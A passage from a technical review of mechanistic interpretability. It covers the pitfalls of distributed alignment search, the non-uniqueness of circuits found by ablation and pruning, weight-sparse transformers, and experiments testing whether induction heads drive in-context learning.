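The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each activation identifies its input, a complex enough map can look up the input and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination into an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, because the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map is effectively a lookup table that contains the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

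The theorem proves only that a map exists, so they also tried to train such maps. They repeated the matching task from the original DAS paper with a three-layer network. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were easier to find. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy.

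The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose variable is the order of the names. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet a non-linear map reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It shows that the map can produce behaviour the network has not learned. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

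Not every alignment succeeded, even with non-linear maps. An algorithm that copies the first item of the matching task stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small. In practice, the danger depends on how powerful the map is and how much data it learns from. They note that the same trade-off arose with probes and that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be. They offer no general rule for alignment maps either.

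### Activations outside their natural range

In the worked example of an unused direction, the patch produced (0, 1), although the network itself only produces (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In the network that checks for two 1s, copying the wrong coordinate produced (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions commonly produce activations unlike those the network produces on its own.

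One reason is geometric. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, some pair of activations will combine to give a point outside the shape. They also measured the shift for three methods in real models: patching along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

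The shift does no harm to a claim about the output if later layers ignore it, or if they read only the sign of a number and the sign stays the same. It does harm when it activates something that natural inputs never activate. In one of their examples, three units read an activation with four coordinates, and the network chooses class A if any of the units is active. The third unit outputs

max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)

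The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network's third unit is at 0 for all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, as intended, but only because the third unit is at 0.5. On natural A inputs, the other two units produce the answer.

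Grant and colleagues suggest moving such an activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. That gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers A. But this point is halfway between the two natural A activations, and no input produces it either, so an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. The repair therefore removes the hidden route without showing how the network recognises A.

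A side effect may also appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the example, an extra input that has no effect in an ordinary run makes the altered network choose a third class. Testing an intervention on one set of prompts would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

To limit the shift, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during the search. The penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of the variables. With Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training with the penalty alone cut a measure of the shift from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, up from 99.7%. Directions with a smaller shift also transferred better to classes left out of training, though the evidence for this comes only from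 small artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift does not guarantee that no hidden route is active.

### Controls for learned interventions

One control is to test what the search learned on inputs that differ from its training data in a relevant way. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear alignment maps for IOI on one set of names and tested them on another. Accuracy was low, so the maps had not learned a general way to read the order of the names. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used held-out problems to test a search for the carried digit in addition. For each of two versions of a model, Boundless DAS trained on 1,024 pairs of problems and selected about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, swapping those dimensions had the predicted effect for one pair (1.6%) in one version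 and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. The learned subspaces are therefore not evidence that the models represent the carry, though the models may represent it in a form this search did not find.

Testing on new inputs does not expose every false result, however. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 small kept its effect on new names and sentence templates, because the disconnected activity it relied on also varied with name order in those inputs. Repeating the search with random weights, a control researchers also use for masks, revealed more in that case. Limiting the map to rotations prevents the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but a linear search produced the misleading MLP direction. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have supplied part of the solution.

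Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because a signal can bypass an MLP but not the residual stream at its own position. They also recommend checking which components write to the learned direction and which read from it. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads write to the residual stream direction and the name movers read from it, which matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by other methods.

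All these checks are hard to evaluate in a real model because nobody knows which interventions are misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore adds hidden pathways to real models. The pathways have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts, so any intervention that works through them is known to be misleading. A detection method can then be scored by how well it identifies these interventions.

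## Controlled experiments: do the tests pick out one circuit, and the right one?

Several circuits may pass the same test, and the one with the best score may not be the best description of the network. Both problems are hard to detect in a large language model, where nobody can list every candidate circuit and the correct one is unknown. Researchers have therefore evaluated the tests on networks small enough to search completely and on models with a known circuit built in.

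### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to try every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

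They then looked for ways to explain each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. To call a neuron a gate, a researcher has to decide which of its activations mean 1 and which mean 0, and there is often more than one way to do this. Suppose a neuron behaves as follows:

| First input | Second input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

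The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.2 count as 1, AND if the cut-off is 0.8, and a copy of the first input if the cut-off is 0.45. Méloux and colleagues accepted an explanation if each neuron's gate was consistent with the gates assigned to the neurons that feed into it. The circuits averaged 535.8 acceptable explanations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. They tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks separately for the two cases where the inputs differ. They matched each algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons and tested the match by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to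 the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explained circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, even though the search had to leave out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because such a network has fewer unneeded parts.

In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209 circuits.

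So many circuits pass partly because the test is lenient. It checks only sufficiency, so a perfect circuit still passes with a useless connection added. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for IOI would probably exclude some of the 85. Choosing the smallest circuit may not solve the problem, because Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm.

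The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both passed a test based on interventions. Someone who only wants to predict or control the output could use either, but the result undermines any claim that the network computes XOR in one of these ways rather than the other.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat the same search and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and it should continue with the target. Each prompt used words from only one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the model's training data. Control prompts used words sampled from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. The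 rule is the same for rare and common words, so there is no obvious reason for their circuits to differ.

They used ACDC, the algorithm that removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With three samples of prompts per condition, this gave 75 circuits. At first the circuits seemed to specialise in particular bands. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words had more edges. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones.

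To test whether these differences reflected different computations, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges that distinguished one band's circuit and measured how much this improved accuracy on that band and on the other conditions. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

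| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band (points) | Accuracy gained elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The added edges helped the other conditions almost as much as their own. The overlap figures also show that most of the structural variation came from the search. In the largest model, two searches on the same band gave circuits nearly as different as two searches on different bands. Yet a circuit found on one band worked about as well on the other band's prompts as on its own.

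ACDC would produce this pattern if the model had several routes that could replace one another, like h1 and h2 in the toy network. Small differences between prompts could then determine which route ACDC keeps.

Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Requiring all five probably fails because it discards an edge whenever one search happens to select a substitute.

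The added edges still helped their own band about 2 points more than they helped the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the choice of replacement values, because it disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros, the added edges had almost no effect in the three largest models, so they could hardly help one band more than another. With averages, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, although it was not statistically significant. The results are strong evidence against largely separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but some specialisation remains possible.

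Another of their experiments swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, as it did for swaps within a band. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream probably already contains the answer, so it could succeed even if the model had found the two answers in different ways.

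They repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement and got similar results. This time the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, so that difference seems specific to the copying task.

### A task with two known mechanisms

Failing to find specialisation means little if the method could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a task with two conditions that they knew used different parts of a model. The first token of each prompt was a cue. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer it had memorised for that token during training.

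They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the rules depended on different components. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect.

They then applied the same search and comparisons to these six models:

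| Comparison | Two circuits for one rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Result of the transfer test | One circuit's accuracy carries over almost completely (ratio 0.999) | Edges specific to one rule do not help with the other |

The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, but the control is an easy case because one rule relies on attention and the other on MLPs. Rare and common words might instead use the same components in slightly different ways, or the same edges at different word positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not search for circuits at that level of detail.

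### Components with or without their other edges

The copying experiments also showed how much a score can depend on which edges the test keeps. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and compared this practice with keeping only those edges. In the largest model, the common edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised it by 85 points, to about 97%. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

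A high score under the looser test is evidence that the chosen components can do the task together, but it is not evidence for the particular edges drawn between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected edges when comparing circuits, and running several searches.

### Changing the form of the prompt

Only the words changed in the copying task. Bayat Makou and colleagues contrast this with work from May 2026 by Franco and colleagues, who changed the templates of IOI prompts, including the order of the names. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, using a method that follows signals between heads in one run without patching. The circuits fell into families and differed systematically between templates.

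They also found that the same name mover head could carry quite different internal signals on different templates while still performing its usual function. So the list of heads in a circuit can stay the same even when the information passing through them changes. This complements the copying result, in which the edges changed but the circuits remained largely interchangeable.

Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one family work on prompts from another, so the families may be different mechanisms, or some may be substitutes like the copying circuits. In either case, a circuit found by averaging over templates could combine parts that no single prompt uses together.

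### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If several circuits pass, researchers need a score to choose between them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the more faithful of two equally sized circuits is also the better one. It uses four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of an acronym. It also uses ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits (Gupta and colleagues, 2024).

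Each circuit received two scores:

- Faithfulness, on 100 prompts: how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, measured by KL divergence. The replacement values came from other prompts, averages or zeros.
- Behaviour, on another 100 prompts: how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. The replacement values always came from other prompts. (For greater-than, this score instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid answer.)

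Geng and colleagues ran four search methods with 30 samples of prompts per task, then compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. A choice is wrong when the circuit rated more faithful has the worse behaviour. The table shows the results for the pretrained models. The loss is how many points worse the chosen circuit's behaviour was, averaged over the wrong choices.

| Search method | Wrong choices, values from other prompts | Mean loss (points) | Wrong choices, zeros | Mean loss (points) |
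|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| Attribution patching with several gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Learned mask over edges | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

On InterpBench, with values from other prompts, the rate of wrong choices ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

Most of the losses with values from other prompts were small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point means 3 answers out of 300. Some wrong choices may therefore reflect chance differences between the two sets of prompts. A circuit can also match the model's probabilities closely and still pick the wrong one of two nearly tied answers. However, across all three kinds of replacement value, the wrong circuit scored better on faithfulness and two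 other common measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and the loss was at least 5 points in 144 of these.

A deeper difficulty is that the measure of behaviour is itself an intervention. Observing a circuit acting alone requires replacing the rest of the model, and here the replacements came from other prompts. When faithfulness uses zeros instead, a wrong choice shows that the two kinds of replacement disagree, but the measure of behaviour favours values from other prompts by design. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism behind them.

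The known circuits in InterpBench provide a more independent check. Geng and colleagues swapped some of a known circuit's edges for others, keeping its size the same, and compared the altered copies with the original. With zeros, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 71.7% of comparisons on one task, and the circuit with the better score behaved 61 points worse on average. With values from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 1.1% of comparisons on that task and at most 9.3% on any of the ten tasks, with average losses below half a point. These results show a serious problem with using zeros but are fairly good evidence for using values from other prompts, at least when one of the candidates is the right circuit.

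Keeping only the selected edges can also fail on InterpBench, because its circuits are lists of components, and each component can send its output anywhere. When Geng and colleagues kept only the edges in the benchmark's diagrams, they lost some of the known computation. For one task, they needed 587 edges to reproduce it instead of 30. A test should therefore keep a component's other edges if the claim is about components, but not if it is about the edges between them.

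### Restoring some of the original signals

Geng and colleagues suggest that wrong choices arise because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit may score well because it still works with the replacement values, while a better circuit may score badly because it depends on supporting signals that the test removed.

To test this, they selected 100 wrong choices that appeared on both sets of prompts and lost at least half a point. For each pair of circuits, they restored the full model's original signals on some of the excluded edges, leaving both circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 combinations, choosing them on one set of prompts and checking them on the other. In 96 cases, at least one combination made the better circuit the more faithful one on both sets.

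In 60 cases, they reversed the choice by restoring only about 5% of the groups of excluded edges, typically one group of 17 edges. These reversals support their explanation more than the ones that restored 80% of the groups, because those put both circuits inside a mostly intact model.

Geng and colleagues point out that restored signals may supply part of the answer that the circuit should have computed. The 96% figure therefore does not mean that restoring signals gives a better test. A search with up to 50 attempts might also reverse many correct choices, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which this happens. The experiment does show that a ranking can depend on a few signals from outside both circuits. Researchers could investigate whether the components that send those signals belong in the circuit.

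### Training models to have smaller circuits

Another approach changes the network instead of the test. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

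The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They found a circuit for each task by pruning:

1. Give each node a switch. A node is much smaller than an attention head. It may be a single neuron, a single number inside a head, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
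2. When a switch is off, replace the node's activation with its average over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the task and the number of active nodes.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss of 0.15. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

This procedure tests sufficiency. To test necessity, they replaced only the circuit's nodes with their averages, and performance fell severely. When they pruned a dense model with the same training loss, its circuits had about 16 times as many edges at any given task loss.

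The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have 41 edges in total, more than three quarters of which are not in the circuit.

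Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. They also correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with two.

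The unpruned model also failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. These failures are better evidence than another pruning score, because the prediction follows from the proposed mechanism and the test needs no replacement values. The simplified account of the circuit still leaves out 59 neurons and attention channels that pruning had kept.

Small circuits are easier to check, but they need not be unique. The XOR network had only six hidden neurons but contained 85 perfect circuits. Pruning for success on a task can also assemble a solution that the full model does not use, as the searches through random weights showed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They write that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which also tests the role assigned to each node.

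Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but it remained difficult to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models trained this way to match the most capable models.

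They therefore also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, on a different task, had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model responds to the translated signals, but a model can respond to a direction it does not normally use.

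## Induction heads: one hypothesis tested across training and model size

Language models usually predict a word better when they have more text before it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that one simple kind of attention head, the induction head, produces most of this improvement in models of every size. Their evidence included both coincidences in timing and ablations. Other researchers have since tested the claim by intervening on larger models and on the training process.

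### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley" (treating each word as one token):

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous token head in an earlier layer records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for positions with a record of "Mrs", and so attends to "Dursley".
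3. The induction head copies what it finds there to the output, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The same two heads can complete "A B … A" with "B" for almost any A and B, because the pair comes from the text, not the weights. A transformer with only one layer can't do this. How much attention a head gives a position depends on the information stored there, and without an earlier head, nothing stored at "Dursley" indicates what came before it.

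Anthropic's researchers first worked out this circuit from the weights of a two-layer transformer without MLPs. An induction circuit in a small model later passed two of Shi and colleagues' three strict tests. Weights are much harder to read in models with MLPs, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, which they call prefix matching, and raises that token's logit. The prefix-matching score measures an attention pattern, which different mechanisms can produce. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism in which the earlier head records the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head attends to the next position.

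### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different things. One is few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model has to continue, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The other is the general improvement in prediction later in a text. Olsson and colleagues measured the improvement with a score that later work calls the token-loss difference:

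token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate particular behaviours.

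They hypothesized that induction heads perform most of this kind of in-context learning in large transformers. These heads might copy earlier text literally or complete a pattern with something similar to what came before, such as the same word in another language.

### The original case

Olsson and colleagues first argued from timing. They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

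The changes in individual predictions also looked like the effect of induction heads. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

For the second argument, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. A head compares what it is looking for with a list of numbers at each position, called the key. In the altered models, the key at position j became a mixture of its own value and the previous position's:

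new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can then include information about "Mrs" without help from a head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning and deeper models developed it earlier in training, as the hypothesis predicts. But the change makes it easier to form any head that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of induction heads.

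Ablation provided the most direct evidence. Across more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models seemed to come from induction heads. For most other heads, removing the head increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that when removing a head impairs ordinary prediction, context has more left to contribute. The measure can therefore increase even when the model gets worse. For example, if an ablation raises the losses at tokens 50 and 500 from 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.5 and 2.9, the model is worse at both positions, but the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6.

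The other arguments concerned larger models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met their definition on random tokens and also performed more abstract tasks. One tracked sentences across English, French and German translations. Another placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category in a made-up classification task. They also argued that the known mechanism could extend to abstract patterns if it matched more abstract features. Finally, they argued that small and large models looked so similar during training that they probably worked the same way.

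They graded each argument themselves. The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Altered architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
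| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not done |
| Examples of abstract heads | None | None | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity across sizes | None | None | Analogy |

They considered the evidence stronger for the more modest claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, grading it strong and causal for both kinds of small model but only medium for large ones. Later papers sometimes omit these distinctions. For example, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that ablating induction heads eliminates most in-context learning, without limiting the finding to small models.

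### Two changes with one cause

If induction heads and in-context learning appear together in dozens of models, this is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't show whether one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that when both appear, the model may be learning to combine layers through the residual stream, so that later heads can use what earlier heads wrote. This would allow induction heads to form, as well as any other heads that need information from an earlier layer. Those other heads could produce much of the improvement in in-context learning, and it would still coincide with the formation of induction heads.

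The number of models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all of Olsson and colleagues' models, apart from a few trained on different data, saw the same tokens in the same order. They could also compare the large models at only 15 points in training, so changes that seemed simultaneous might have happened at different times.

Timing is also less informative when many heads and abilities develop together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked several kinds of head in Pythia models. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. The ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately, and so did successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues conclude that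 these heads are probably responsible for the new abilities. They had confirmed by path patching that these kinds of head belong to the circuits, which is good evidence that the abilities depend on them. But the timing can't show how much each kind contributes to an ability. Successor behaviour later declined while performance on the greater-than task did not, so an ability can also persist after the head behaviour that appeared with it has weakened.

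### What an induction head needs in order to form

Researchers can intervene on training to find out what produces an induction head. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes one such study, in which Singh and colleagues (2024) clamped parts of the network, holding them at chosen values, to examine how the subcomponents of an induction head affect the sudden change in training.

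*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a related experiment on a simplified model whose behaviour depends on 19 quantities. Three of them grew large during training, and together they implement an induction head. When the experimenters allowed only these three to change, the head still emerged, slightly faster than when all 19 could change, so in this model it doesn't depend on changes in the other 16.

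Şahin and colleagues tried something similar in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They patched the output of an early layer with a strong previous token head from a partly trained copy of the model into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads, whose weights were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Three of the heads that responded also ranked among the top five at the end of ordinary training. The rise is small, but it suggests that some heads start with a slight tendency towards induction and lack only the information about previous tokens.

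These experiments explain how induction heads form, but not how much a trained language model relies on them.

### Ablation beyond the smallest models

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model. Later researchers tested selected heads instead. Bansal and colleagues (2023) and Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that removing induction heads significantly reduced few-shot accuracy, according to Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). These results seemed to extend the hypothesis from the loss-based measure to few-shot learning.

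*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences whose structure they had to learn from the context. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

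Removing only one head gives less consistent results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the damage on a copying task with that from removing 24 random heads. The effect was significant in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, even though every model had a head with a prefix-matching score above 0.86. Other induction heads may have compensated for the missing one. Removing the whole MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage, so the result is evidence that induction heads contribute to copying, but not that they matter more than MLPs.

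### Function-vector heads

In 2023, two groups found another candidate mechanism for few-shot learning. From a few attention heads, they extracted a list of numbers that stands for a task, such as giving a country's capital. Adding this "function vector" to the model's activations makes it perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for its part in this as follows:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task.
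2. Write corrupted prompts in which the example answers no longer match their questions.
3. Patch the average into a run on a corrupted prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score included none of the top 2% by induction score (prefix matching). In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. The typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads could therefore also remove heads that matter for another reason.

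To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated each ablation but left the top 2% of the other kind of head intact. They ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, nothing protected | Falls more than with random heads | — |
| Induction heads, function-vector heads protected | Falls about as much as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Changes more than without function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, but the gap narrows with size |
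| Function-vector heads, induction heads protected | Falls substantially, and the gap to induction heads widens with size | Changes less |

Most of the apparent effect of induction heads on few-shot tasks therefore came from the few that were also function-vector heads, except in the smallest model, where induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally.

The comparison is not quite even. The function-vector score measures how much a head changes the answers to few-shot prompts in a patching experiment, while the induction score measures where the head attends in random text. Choosing heads by function-vector score therefore selects ones already known to influence few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt partly dealt with this by using separate tasks to choose the heads and to test them. Excluding heads that rank highly on both scores from the ablation also assumes that their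 contribution isn't induction, which ablating whole heads can't determine. Even so, the models kept reasonable few-shot accuracy without most of their strongest induction heads, which is hard to reconcile with those heads being the main mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began training with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. But this is again evidence from timing, and the same heads might have developed without an induction stage.

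### Training a model not to copy

Şahin and colleagues tested this by removing much of the incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the model's loss on any token that induction could have predicted. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in the text, predicting "Dursley" after a later "Mrs" doesn't count toward the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. A stricter version also excluded near matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which raised the share to 52.5%.

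Intervening on the incentive worked better than intervening on the heads. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads directly, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still copied by attending to a neighbouring position, so a low prefix-matching score does not prove that a model has stopped copying. Resetting induction heads to random weights as soon as they formed left a smaller model with three times as many.

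With HAPAX, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than in an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, and 89% lower with the stricter version. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. After 5,000 training steps, copying accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the random control and 13.3% for HAPAX. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

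They then gave the models few-shot tasks with five examples. In abstractive tasks, the model must give an answer it can't copy, such as the capital of Egypt. In extractive tasks, the answer is part of the question, as when the model must pick the first of five items.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
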